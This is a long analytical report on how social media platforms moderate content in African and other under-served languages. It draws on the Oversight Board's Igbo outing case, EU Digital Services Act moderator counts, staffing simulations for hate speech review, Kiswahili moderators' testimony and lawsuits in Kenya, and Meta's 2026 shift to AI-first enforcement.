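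An English speaker watching with the sound off could probably have found all four violations. The men's faces and injuries were visible, and the caption accused and ridiculed them. In the Igbo speech, one man gave his name and confessed under apparent coercion, which made the outing more serious.

According to Meta, the reviewers seem to have considered only the part of the bullying policy that covers claims about a private person's relationships or sexuality. Under that part, Meta removes a claim only if the person depicted reports it, with a matching name and face. A moderator can check this without understanding the post. None of the people who reported the video appeared in it, so the reviewers cleared it.

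The test was also a poor fit for the situation, because one of the beaten men would have had to report the video himself and confirm to Meta that he was the person accused of a crime. Most of the reports users sent were about hate speech or violence, and the post did break the hate speech rules.

Meta's rules on outing may have added to the confusion. Meta has one rule for at-scale reviewers and a similar one that only its specialists can apply, after escalation. The public version of the at-scale rule did not define "outing-risk group". Reviewers had a list of these groups in their internal guidance, but users could not see it.

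After Meta had removed the original video, the Board's researchers found copies dating back to December 2023, some of them in Facebook groups. Meta then removed those copies and added the video to a bank that its software uses to recognise and remove matching content. The software can match a video in any language once someone has added it to the bank, so language doesn't explain why the copies stayed up, either. Because of the delay, the person who posted the video also avoided a standard strike, which Meta does not apply to violations more than 90 days old.

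The most direct cause of the wrong decisions seems to be that the reviewers didn't check the other policies. An Igbo-speaking reviewer who applied only the bullying rule would have cleared the video too. But a reviewer who understood the man as he gave his name and confessed might well have thought of the rule on outing, so Meta probably missed a chance to catch the mistake because the video's language was mislabelled. Separating the two causes properly would require knowing how often Meta's reviewers miss outing in posts entirely in English.

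### The Board's recommendations and what Meta did

The table compares Meta's first answers to the Board's four non-binding recommendations with their status in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, as updated in August 2026.

| Recommendation | Answer, December 2024 | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give examples of outing-risk groups in the public rule | Implement in full | In part, in progress |
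| Assess how accurately reviewers enforce the at-scale outing rule | Implement in part | In part, in progress |
| Identify unsupported languages precisely and translate them accurately | Implement in part | In part, complete |
| Send posts containing an unsupported language to language-agnostic review, even if they mix languages, and let reviewers redirect them there | Implement in part | In part, complete |

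Meta disagreed with part of the fourth recommendation. It told the Oversight Board that a post in an unsupported language is often better handled in a regional queue, where reviewers know the local context even if they don't speak the language. It argued that language-agnostic reviewers would know even less about both. Meta said its review tool already let moderators send a post to another language team or to language-agnostic review. When a post mixes languages, moderators judge the parts they understand and pass it on with notes.

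The argument for regional queues is plausible. A Nigerian reviewer who speaks Hausa or Yoruba but no Igbo would probably know about the country's laws on same-sex relationships and recognise how dangerous the video was. But that reviewer would still need a translation to know what the men said. The benefit also shrinks as the region gets larger, since someone from Kenya may know little about south-eastern Nigeria. Meta said that its assessments supported the use of regional knowledge, but its reply included no figures comparing the two kinds of queue.

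Redirecting a post also depends on a reviewer noticing the need. A reviewer who can settle a case by checking whether the person who reported the video appears in it has little reason to listen to the speech. Automatic routing would not depend on the reviewer noticing, but it would need software that processes the video's audio as well as its caption.

Some evidence suggests that Meta expanded its review capacity. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta described a new review site serving as a "language hub for Sub-Saharan Africa" and said it had added support for several languages over the past year. It did not name the site or the languages, so it is unclear whether Igbo was one of them.

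The site may be in Ghana. Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) reported that moderation had moved there after Meta's layoffs in Kenya. According to lawyers quoted in eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*, about 150 moderators worked in Accra for the contractor Majorel. One moderator had moved there from East Africa, so a reviewer at a West African site does not necessarily know West Africa.

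Meta's "complete" label means that it did what it promised in its reply, which was less than the Board had asked for. The Board had said it would consider the third recommendation implemented when Meta shared data indicating more accurate routing and review in unsupported languages, and the fourth when Meta shared data on how well the redirecting option worked. Meta's update for the second half of 2024 included neither, though Meta may have given the Board figures privately. Its 2026 announcement of much wider language coverage named no languages, so it does not show whether Meta met the Board's conditions.

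Progress on the other two recommendations has been slow. Meta first promised to add the examples of outing-risk groups in full, then reduced this to a partial change, and reported for the second half of 2025 that it was still finalising the wording. A shortage of Igbo speakers probably doesn't explain the delay in adding a sentence to the public rules.

Meta had trouble assessing accuracy because its reviewers record cases of outing only under the broader category "harm against people", and it cannot easily pick out those decisions later. It offered to measure the broader category instead. By the second half of 2025, it had too little data support even for that and was weighing the work against other company priorities. It postponed its next update to the third quarter of 2026.

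Even a completed assessment might not have shown whether Igbo posts fare worse, because the Board did not ask for results by language in this case. It had asked for them in an earlier hate speech case, and Meta reported in response that it had launched a first version of a system for measuring enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness. Precision is about wrongful removals, so it would not count a video that reviewers wrongly left up. The measure of reviewer effectiveness might count such a video if someone who understands Igbo rechecks the reviewers' decisions.

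Meta has put more emphasis on wrongful removals in general. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) presented reduced "over-enforcement" as one of the main results of the company's work with the Board. Meta's report on the second half of 2025 also described a company-wide shift from automated detection to user reports. That shift may change little at the detection stage for a language Meta's classifiers handle badly. In the Igbo case, users had already sent 112 reports, and the failure came when moderators reviewed them.

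## Moderators counted by language under European law

Meta told the Oversight Board only that it had a few Igbo speakers, but it must report how many moderators it has for European languages. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires this of "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. These disclosures are the best public evidence of how companies divide their moderators among languages.

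### What the Act makes platforms publish

Article 42 of the Act requires each of these platforms to report twice a year how many people moderate the service it offers in the EU, broken down by the official languages of the member states. The platform must also describe the moderators' qualifications and publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is in each language.

Meta has to report how many moderators it has for each of the EU's 24 official languages. These include Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Hausa or Amharic, which have tens of millions each. Many Africans use English, French or Portuguese, which are on the list, but Meta only has to count staff who work on its European service. A count of French-speaking moderators doesn't show how many could follow an argument in Kinshasa or Abidjan.

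The same rule leaves out Arabic, although about five million people in the EU speak it. In *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, Haj Taleb (2026) proposes adding any language that enough people use on a platform within the EU, starting with Arabic. Her other candidates include Turkish, Urdu and Chinese, but no sub-Saharan African language. If the people suing Meta in Kenya won their demand for proof of adequate staffing, the company would have to disclose similar staffing information for African languages.

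Companies don't always follow the European rule. The EU introduced a standard template in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports that use it in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages. X, formerly Twitter, covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content.

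The new reports include recall, which platforms rarely published before. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. Accuracy is the share of all the system's decisions that are right, and it is almost useless when harmful posts are rare. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly flag about 20 harmless ones. It would still classify about 99.95% of the posts correctly, which rounds to 100%.

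These are the companies' own figures, and they may not all measure the same thing. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and almost 100% for advertisements, possibly because it calculated the two differently. Still, a regulator can question Facebook's 52%, whereas the Act provides no comparable figure for Hausa.

### Moderators in proportion to posts

A count of moderators means little unless we also know how much content they cover. Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, collected the counts that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn reported between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They averaged each platform's counts over the period and assumed a platform had no moderators for any EU language it did not mention.

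The researchers could estimate the amount of content in each language only for X and YouTube. For X they used all 375 million tweets posted publicly on one day in September 2022, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They identified the languages with software and adjusted its results to match the judgments of native speakers. They then divided the number of moderators in each language by the amount of content and compared the result with English.

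X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. Spanish had 7% of that:

27 × 0.07 ≈ 1.9 moderators per million daily posts

If a moderator reads 100 posts an hour for eight hours, 27 moderators can read 21,600 posts a day, or about 2% of a million. At the Spanish rate, moderators can read about 1,500, or 0.15%. Spanish and Arabic each had 7% of the English rate, and Portuguese had 9%. The gap was much smaller on YouTube, where the three languages averaged 55% of the English rate.

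X's October 2023 report, which listed 2,294 moderators, shows the same pattern. Daily Dot noted that fewer than a tenth of them primarily spoke a language other than English. The table compares some of these counts with each language's share of tweets, excluding retweets, on one day in September 2022.

| Language | Moderators | Share of tweets | Moderators per 1% of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 2,000 | 27.6% | over 72 |
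| German | 81 | 0.7% | 116 |
| French | 52 | 1.6% | 33 |
| Spanish | 20 | 6.7% | 3 |

This cruder method puts Spanish at about 4% of the English rate rather than 7%, probably because the table uses a single report and Twitter's own language labels. German has a higher rate than English. Bulgarian also did in *Language Disparities*, but X had so few Bulgarian moderators that hiring or losing one would greatly change the result. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as much content.

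YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least one moderator for nearly every official EU language. Among the smaller platforms, about 16 million of X's EU users (14%) lived in countries whose national language had no moderator, as did 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users.

The ratios for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic may be somewhat too low, because companies had to list moderators for the European service but the tweets came from all over the world. If X had Spanish-speaking moderators for Latin America and left them out of its European report, the true Spanish ratio would be higher. The English ratio is only a point of comparison, and its 27 moderators per million posts may be far too few.

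X had twenty moderators for Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a shortage of people to hire cannot explain the number. De Gregorio and Stremlau, who study moderation in Africa, link unequal investment to how profitable companies think a market is. That explanation fits X's figures better than scarce expertise does, although the figures alone cannot establish the company's reasons.

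### How much hate speech the reported staff could review

A second study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used the same day of tweets to estimate what such staffing levels would mean for users. It sampled tweets in eight languages: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian. It also took samples from four countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, where Twitter users wrote mainly in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own hate speech policy. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

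Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% overstates Twitter's enforcement, because some users had deleted their own tweets. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of them.

The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks every tweet by how hateful it seems and moderators start at the top of the list. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is

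N = M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators working on hate speech in the language, r is the number of tweets each reads per hour, h is the hours worked per day and k is the number of moderators who read each tweet. The study set r at 100, h at 8 and k at 3. It assumed that 31% of X's moderators worked on hate speech, because that was the share of manual moderation decisions that concerned it in 2024.

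The study's figures imply roughly 1.3 million original tweets a day in German and 12 million in Spanish. The 81 German-speaking moderators could read about 6,700 German tweets a day, or about one in 200. The 20 Spanish-speaking moderators could read about 1,650 Spanish tweets a day, or about one in 7,000.

Because the classifier puts likely hate speech near the top, moderators would find a larger share of it than these fractions. They would review about 25% of all hateful tweets in German, the highest share of any language with reported staffing, and about 1% in Spanish.

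Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how much exposure to hate speech this would prevent, using likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes as a stand-in for views. For this estimate, they ranked tweets by engagement as well as apparent hatefulness. Prompt removal would have prevented about a quarter of exposure on average across the six languages with reported staffing, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Roughly 1,000 moderators would have achieved a large reduction in German, but a similar result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many. Arabic had about nine times as many tweets as German, and the classifier was worse at ranking them.

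The staffing figures date from 2023, a year after the tweets. Elon Musk bought Twitter in between and cut its workforce, so the company probably had more moderators at the time of the tweets than the simulation includes. The results do not describe X's staffing in 2026 either. The assumption that three people read every tweet is deliberately cautious. With one reader per tweet, the same staff could review three times as many tweets, but would make more mistakes.

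The number of moderators differed greatly between languages, but the study found no clear link between a tweet's language and whether it was removed. Even in German, where a national law threatened fines of up to €50 million, the removal rate was no higher than in other languages. Because hateful tweets are rare, the samples could have revealed only large differences. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that oversight is weaker where monitoring expertise is scarce, since Twitter's enforcement against hate speech in 2022 was poor in English and German too.

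Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was close to zero. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persisted because of how Twitter used its resources rather than technical limits. They estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and about $21 million for German.

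Their cost estimates show that a lack of good training data makes human review more expensive, because a company with a poor classifier needs people to read many more harmless posts for every hateful one they find. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue. Much of that comes from Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers were weakest, despite low assumed wages, such as $4.53 an hour for Arabic compared with $20 for English.

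### What the results suggest for Hausa and Amharic

Neither study covers a language of sub-Saharan Africa. The 2026 study considered only languages that were widely used on the platform and had at least one public dataset labelled for hate speech. Its Nigerian and Kenyan samples are in English and rely on the locations people gave in their profiles, which the researchers could use for only about a quarter of users.

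Coverage was so low partly because there are so many Spanish and Arabic tweets. Hausa and Amharic probably have far fewer posts, and hiring even a few moderators for a smaller language could make a large difference. In a language with 100,000 posts a day, ten moderators working only on hate speech could review about 2,700 of them, or 2.7%, under the study's assumptions. In the study, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the classifier's ranking. If a classifier for this language did as well, the ten moderators could review nearly half of its hate speech, a much larger share than X's staff could manage in German.

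But if the classifier ranked posts no better than chance, the same ten people would see only 2.7% of the hate speech. Hate speech classifiers make many more errors in some African languages. The calculation also assumes that the software recognises the language, which it failed to do with the Igbo video. With no moderators, M is zero and nobody reviews any posts, however good the classifier is.

The difference between languages therefore probably extends to Hausa and Amharic, but the percentages do not, because they come from short texts on Twitter, while much of the harmful content described in Ethiopia and Nigeria was on Facebook or TikTok, often in video. Repeating the calculation for Amharic on Facebook would require the number of Amharic moderators, the number of Amharic posts and a labelled random sample of those posts, all of which Meta could produce.

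English and other European languages are also a poor standard for comparison, because coverage in German is low. If Meta raised Amharic coverage to the level simulated for German, moderators would still never see three-quarters of the hateful posts.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The 2022 tweets were available because Twitter then gave academics broad access to its data. Researchers now have to rely mainly on Article 40 of the DSA and on tools that the companies run themselves.

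Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Researchers apply to the platform for data that is already public. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep personal data secure. Non-profit groups can qualify. To get internal data, researchers must meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to act on the request or explain a refusal or delay. Regulators began accepting these applications on 29 October 2025.

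An African university can apply for access to platform data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* found no geographical requirement in the definition of a research organisation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides requests about platforms established in Ireland and accepts direct applications in English.

A bigger obstacle is that both kinds of access are only for research on systemic risks in the EU. A university in Kano could ask for data on hate speech among Hausa speakers in Europe, but a study of how Facebook moderates Hausa in Nigeria would not qualify on its own. It might qualify if the researchers could show that a moderation failure in Nigeria also affected people in the EU, for example because the same classifier handles posts from both places.

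Under the draft rules, a regulator also had to consult its data protection authority if personal data would be sent outside Europe, unless the EU had recognised the receiving country's privacy protection as adequate. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* gives nine examples of countries with that status, none in Africa. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* says many universities in the global South cannot afford the security measures applicants have to describe.

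Platforms have also resisted giving European researchers access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. In December it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, the first fine under the law.

Meta's own tool, the Meta Content Library, does not require research to concern the EU. Approved researchers can search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see figures such as view counts. Applicants must belong to a university or a non-profit organisation that has research as a main activity. The Secure Data Access Center, a French data centre, reviews applications. In 2023 Meta said it accepted applications from researchers worldwide, with some exceptions. Researchers at universities in Addis Ababa or Lagos can therefore apply, and Meta's own computing environment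 is free. The alternative, run by SOMAR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, started charging users in January 2026, according to its *FAQ*.

The library leaves out posts from four countries, and Meta lists Togo among them. A researcher studying Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, would see no posts from Togo.

The library replaced CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that journalists, fact-checkers and researchers used to follow how public posts spread. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Commercial newspapers do not qualify for access under the library's rules, so African newsrooms lost a way to detect harmful posts as they spread. The loss matters most for languages that few academics study, where journalists do much of the monitoring.

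TikTok opened its research interface in 2023, first to universities in the United States and then to those in Europe, so African institutions could not use it at the start.

Better access to public posts would help researchers detect failures but not fully explain them. The Content Library does not include user reports, classifier scores or moderators' decisions. A view count for the posts about Professor Meareg Amare, for example, would not show how far Facebook's recommendations had spread them. Article 40 could give researchers that kind of internal data, but only for risks in the EU.

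Outsiders can still test some features without special access. *YouTube's Safety Features Lost In Translation* checked 16 kinds of safety panel, such as labels from fact-checkers and notices about who funds a news channel, in all 83 languages that YouTube supports. Only English had all 16, and African languages had very few. The researchers used YouTube's public pages and built a website that tracks which panels appear in each language.

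## Kiswahili moderation and the move to automated review

No law requires platforms to count their Kiswahili moderators, so the best public evidence of how these moderators work comes from the moderators themselves. Elswah (2024) interviewed 23 people between July and September 2024 for *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation. Fourteen were current or former Kiswahili moderators for contractors in Kenya. The others were content creators, lawyers, digital rights advocates and one employee of an American platform. Elswah also surveyed 143 frequent social media users, about two-thirds of them Kenyan and the rest Tanzanian, and held a discussion with ten East African language researchers.

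More than 78% of respondents were worried about misleading and inciting posts. Of the 107 who had reported a post, 46% said the platform had acted on it, about a quarter said it had done nothing, and another quarter did not know what had happened. Respondents were not a random sample, and some of the reported posts may not have broken any rule, so these figures don't give a moderation error rate.

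One Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account impersonating her relative. A month later the account was still there, so she contacted someone she knew at Meta, who told her to email him. The account was gone less than two hours after she sent the email. Meta could evidently confirm and fix the problem quickly, but her earlier reports had not reached anyone who did.

### Three approaches to one language

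Elswah found three approaches to moderating Kiswahili, which differ in where the moderators come from and whether the rules vary by country.

| Platform | What its Kiswahili moderators review | Rules | Where moderators come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Kiswahili posts and English posts from anywhere | The same everywhere | Almost all from Kenya |
| TikTok | Kiswahili and English posts from East Africa | Some vary by country | Almost all from Kenya |
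| JamiiForums | Posts from their own country | Applied according to local context | Each country covered |

Meta's moderators in Nairobi spent part of their time on posts unrelated to East Africa. One recalled reviewing English posts from Norway, the United States and Zimbabwe. A count of Meta's Kiswahili moderators would therefore overstate how much Kiswahili they could review. Meta has since ended this work in Nairobi, so these accounts may not fit its present arrangements.

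TikTok adapts some of its rules to local context. A moderator told Elswah that videos of khat, a leaf people chew as a stimulant, were allowed if they came from Kenya, where it is a cash crop, but had to be tagged as drug content if they came from Tanzania. Another said that TikTok makes an exception for bare-breasted women at traditional ceremonies. But understanding what a Tanzanian means is harder than knowing that a rule differs in Tanzania, and TikTok's contractor hired almost nobody from that country.

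JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion platform founded in 2006, has moderators from each Kiswahili-speaking country it covers review posts from that country, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. Its software removes spam and insults. It also hides posts that several users have reported, and a moderator then makes the final decision. A staff member said that local knowledge helps the platform refuse removal requests from governments, because its moderators understand why officials want a post taken down.

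Digital rights activists praised JamiiForums to Elswah, but she had no error rates for comparing it with Meta or TikTok. JamiiForums has about three million users a day, and its approach would cost much more on a larger platform. Hiding posts after several reports also lets an organised group silence someone until a moderator intervenes. Still, JamiiForums shows that a company much smaller than Meta could find moderators in several East African countries.

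### How dialect, Sheng and mixed languages cause errors

The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania, but in Kenya it usually means "gay". A Kenyan moderator could mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for an insult and remove it. A Tanzanian moderator could read the word as "friend" in a Kenyan post and leave up an attempt to expose someone's sexuality.

Quality checks may not catch such errors. When Kenyan moderators did not understand a Tanzanian post, they asked colleagues or a quality analyst, who was usually Kenyan too. One former moderator said the analyst would tell her to decide and discuss it later in training, and that she lost points if her decision was wrong. A moderator's accuracy score in such a system measures how often the analyst agrees with her, so if both misread a post in the same way, the company records a correct decision.

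Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili associated with young people in Nairobi, changes too fast for most training data to stay current. It is based on Kiswahili grammar but borrows heavily from English, Hindi and other Kenyan languages. New words come from songs, memes and political events, and they differ between parts of the city. A classifier trained on last year's posts has no examples of insults coined since then. Much of the available Kiswahili text also comes from sources such as religious works and Wikipedia, which are not written in Sheng.

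Many Kenyans and Tanzanians also mix Kiswahili and English within a sentence. Software that assigns each post a single language may label such a post English, as Meta's did with the Igbo video, and send it to a classifier or reviewer able to interpret only the English part.

The researchers at Elswah's discussion had built Kiswahili datasets that include some of this variety, but they had little money to label them, and some used ChatGPT instead. If ChatGPT mislabels text in Sheng, a classifier trained on its labels will learn the same mistakes.

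Errors can also start in Meta's list of slurs. In 2025 the Oversight Board considered a Kenyan post containing *tugeges*, a word from Kikuyu, another Kenyan language. The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) disputed Meta's definition of the word as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. According to the journal, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission regards it more as a political term for blind followers. If the journal is right, even a Kikuyu-speaking moderator who followed Meta's list would have misjudged the post.

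Elswah had earlier found similar problems with the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb. The classifiers' training data left out much of the region's variety, and moderators handled posts from across the Arab world, including posts in dialects they often did not understand. In both cases, companies treated a language spoken in many countries as if it were the same everywhere. Arabic and Kiswahili both have many speakers, so companies could have avoided some of these errors by hiring from more countries.

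### Recruitment, pay and pace

Most Kiswahili moderators work for contractors, not for the platforms. After Sama stopped moderating for Meta in early 2023, Majorel, now owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance, briefly took over the work in Nairobi. Elswah's interviewees said Majorel also began moderating for TikTok in 2023, covering sub-Saharan Africa. Contractors favour Kenya because it has many young English speakers who will accept low wages, and because they can fairly easily bring in workers from other African countries.

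Interviewers avoided describing the moderation job, and several applicants thought they would be creating content. Training used milder images than moderators later saw at work. One woman was shocked when she started but stayed because the money was "a bit good" and she doubted she could find another job like it.

Moderators in one of the lawsuits against Meta say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Some of the plaintiffs told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that they were paid $414 a month. The two figures are consistent, since a moderator earning $2.20 an hour would make $414 in about 188 hours, or a full-time month. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that much higher pay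 would distort local labour markets.

Most of the moderators Elswah interviewed reviewed hundreds of items a day, and one had a target of 1,000. In an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that leaves

7 × 3,600 / 1,000 ≈ 25 seconds per item

Moderators said they often watched only part of a video before deciding. In 25 seconds, a moderator can recognise a beheading but has no time to ask a Tanzanian colleague about a phrase, even if they have such a colleague. Moderators also skipped counselling because it reduced the number of items they could complete.

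AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes similar pressure at outsourcing firms. Workers said that software scored their speed and accuracy, and that the scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Aman, a pseudonymous moderator from Tigray, had to judge large numbers of posts about the war in his own region. He probably understood these posts better than most of his colleagues did, but many were ambiguous, and he said that the difficult ones lowered his scores and his bonus.

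These testimonies come from a small number of people, most of them anonymous and some in disputes with their former employers, but their accounts of recruitment, pace and scoring closely match. The testimonies don't show how many more mistakes moderators make when they have 25 seconds to decide instead of two minutes. Meta or TikTok could find out by having people recheck a sample of decisions without a time limit.

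### How companies lose experienced moderators

Moderators gradually learn which words are insults, which rumours are dangerous and how people disguise both. Some of Elswah's Kenyan interviewees had picked up Tanzanian usage this way. Companies lose that knowledge when experienced moderators leave.

When Sama stopped moderating for Meta in January 2023, about 200 moderators in Nairobi lost their jobs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the closure particularly affected people who handled additional languages such as Hausa and Zulu. Majorel recruited new staff instead of hiring the dismissed moderators, who allege that Meta told it to. Meta lost trained reviewers in languages for which it had few.

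AlgorithmWatch's interviewees also described being "on the bench", when a firm stops giving someone work and pay but expects them to stay available. This could last for months, and one woman was never called back. Workers with skills that other employers want will probably leave for good during such a gap.

Confidentiality rules limit what former moderators can pass on. One of Elswah's interviewees told people he was "an IT agent" because he could not disclose his real job. According to Muthoni, an exit form filed in a 2026 lawsuit forbids former Sama employees for five years from disclosing information about their work. Some secrecy is reasonable, since people could use details of a platform's methods to evade its rules. But a moderator who notices that a classifier keeps missing a Sheng insult cannot safely tell a university researcher, who might be able to confirm the problem.

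In response, more than 150 moderators voted in 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union, and many moderators exchange information in online groups. The union mainly aims to improve working conditions, but it also keeps experienced moderators in touch with one another after they lose their jobs.

### The moderators' lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in May 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* summarises his claims that misleading job advertisements, some for "call centre agents", amounted to forced labour, and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Motaung wants outsourced moderators to receive the same pay scale and health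 care as Meta's own employees, and wants an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office.

In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over the closure of the Nairobi centre. Meta argued in both cases that it is not based in Kenya and never employed the moderators. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, traces how the courts dealt with this:

- In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, partly because it sells advertising in Kenya.
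- In the dismissal case, a judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer". In June 2023 he ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care.
- Mediation began in August 2023 and failed. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.
- In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals and allowed both cases to proceed.

The court has since combined the two cases. On 22 April 2026 it summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, for cross-examination on her written statement that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court also summoned people who had given statements for Sama, and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. Almost four years after he first sued, it had not set a hearing date. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny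 the moderators' claims and say that mental health professionals were available to them.

Muthoni reported that 30 more former Sama workers sued for 3.6 billion shillings in August 2026. The article describes their work as mostly labelling images, video and audio to train AI, including recordings from Meta's smart glasses, although its headline calls them moderators. The workers also want the court to cancel their confidentiality agreements, which would make it easier for them to talk to researchers.

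In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, Ngugi (2026) reported that by November 2026 The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology industry, was calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. Better pay and treatment would probably help platforms keep experienced staff in Kenya, but they would also give companies a reason to move the work to a cheaper country or automate it.

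### What TikTok's removal figures leave out

TikTok removed 884,591 videos uploaded in Kenya between January and March 2026, according to *TikTok removes 884,591 videos in Kenya over community guideline violations* (Omondi, 2026). TikTok found 99.7% of them before any user reported them and removed 96.3% within 24 hours of posting. It also interrupted 103,847 live broadcasts.

The 99.7% is a proactive removal rate, meaning that TikTok found about 881,900 of the removed videos itself and removed the other 2,700 or so after reports. The table uses three invented values for the number of harmful videos that TikTok missed, on the assumption that every removal was correct.

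| Harmful videos missed | Proactive removal rate | Share of harmful videos TikTok found itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 99% |
| 900,000 | 99.7% | 49% |
| 8,000,000 | 99.7% | 10% |

The published rate is the same in every row, so it cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

A national figure can also hide a complete failure in one language. Suppose people in Kenya posted 20,000 harmful videos in Sheng, TikTok's software found none of them, and moderators removed 1,000 after reports. Those 1,000 could all be among the 2,700 reported videos. The national rate would still be 99.7%, even though 19,000 harmful Sheng videos remained online.

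Kenya's rate is slightly higher than TikTok's global rate of 99.3%. User reports therefore led to 0.3% of removals in Kenya, compared with 0.7% worldwide. TikTok's software may work better on Kenyan videos, but Kenyans may also report fewer videos, or moderators may reject more of their reports. Elswah's survey shows that some users in Kenya report posts without seeing any result.

TikTok removed more than 184 million videos worldwide in the quarter, about 97% of them automatically, and restored 8.8 million, or about 5% of the total, after another review. At the same rate, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 42,000 videos in Kenya, though the true number could be higher if few creators appeal or if the second reviewer does not understand the language.

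### Meta's plan to rely on AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors to moderate its platforms and more on AI. Meta says it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a new system has done better than the existing one in every test. Its own staff will continue to write the rules and evaluate the systems, and will make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

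There is a good case for this plan. Software can check far more posts than people can, and it would spare many moderators from watching videos of torture and child abuse. Language models have improved quickly, and Meta says that its new systems understand regional slang and code words that change rapidly. If these systems can keep up with Sheng, they might do better than a tired moderator who has 25 seconds to decide.

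The results that Meta published with the announcement are promising but say nothing about individual languages:

- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- Systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much of it as people did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%.

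Language may also matter less for these tasks than for detecting hate speech. An AI system can recognise a scam partly from a suspicious web address, and an impersonator partly from a copied photograph. Recognising that *shoga* is an insult in one post and a greeting in another requires knowledge of how people in each country speak.

Kiswahili has so many speakers that it is almost certainly among the languages covered by Meta's 98% figure. But Meta has published no precision or recall figures for Kiswahili, let alone separate ones for Kenya and Tanzania. The accuracy figures Meta publishes under European law cover only the EU's official languages.

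If the experienced reviewers whose decisions Meta uses to test its AI were all Kenyan, a system that misread Tanzanian posts in the same way as they did would score well. A better test would use a random sample of posts from each country, labelled by several people who live there. If the sample contained *n* harmful posts and the system caught a share *p* of them, the 95% margin of error for its recall would be about

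1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 harmful posts and recall of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If harmful posts were as rare as hateful tweets in the 2022 sample by Tonneau and colleagues (0.29%), people would have to read about 34,000 posts per country to find 100. That is a lot of work for a university, but Kenyan moderators with a target of 1,000 items a day would finish it in a combined 34 working days, or longer if they took more care.

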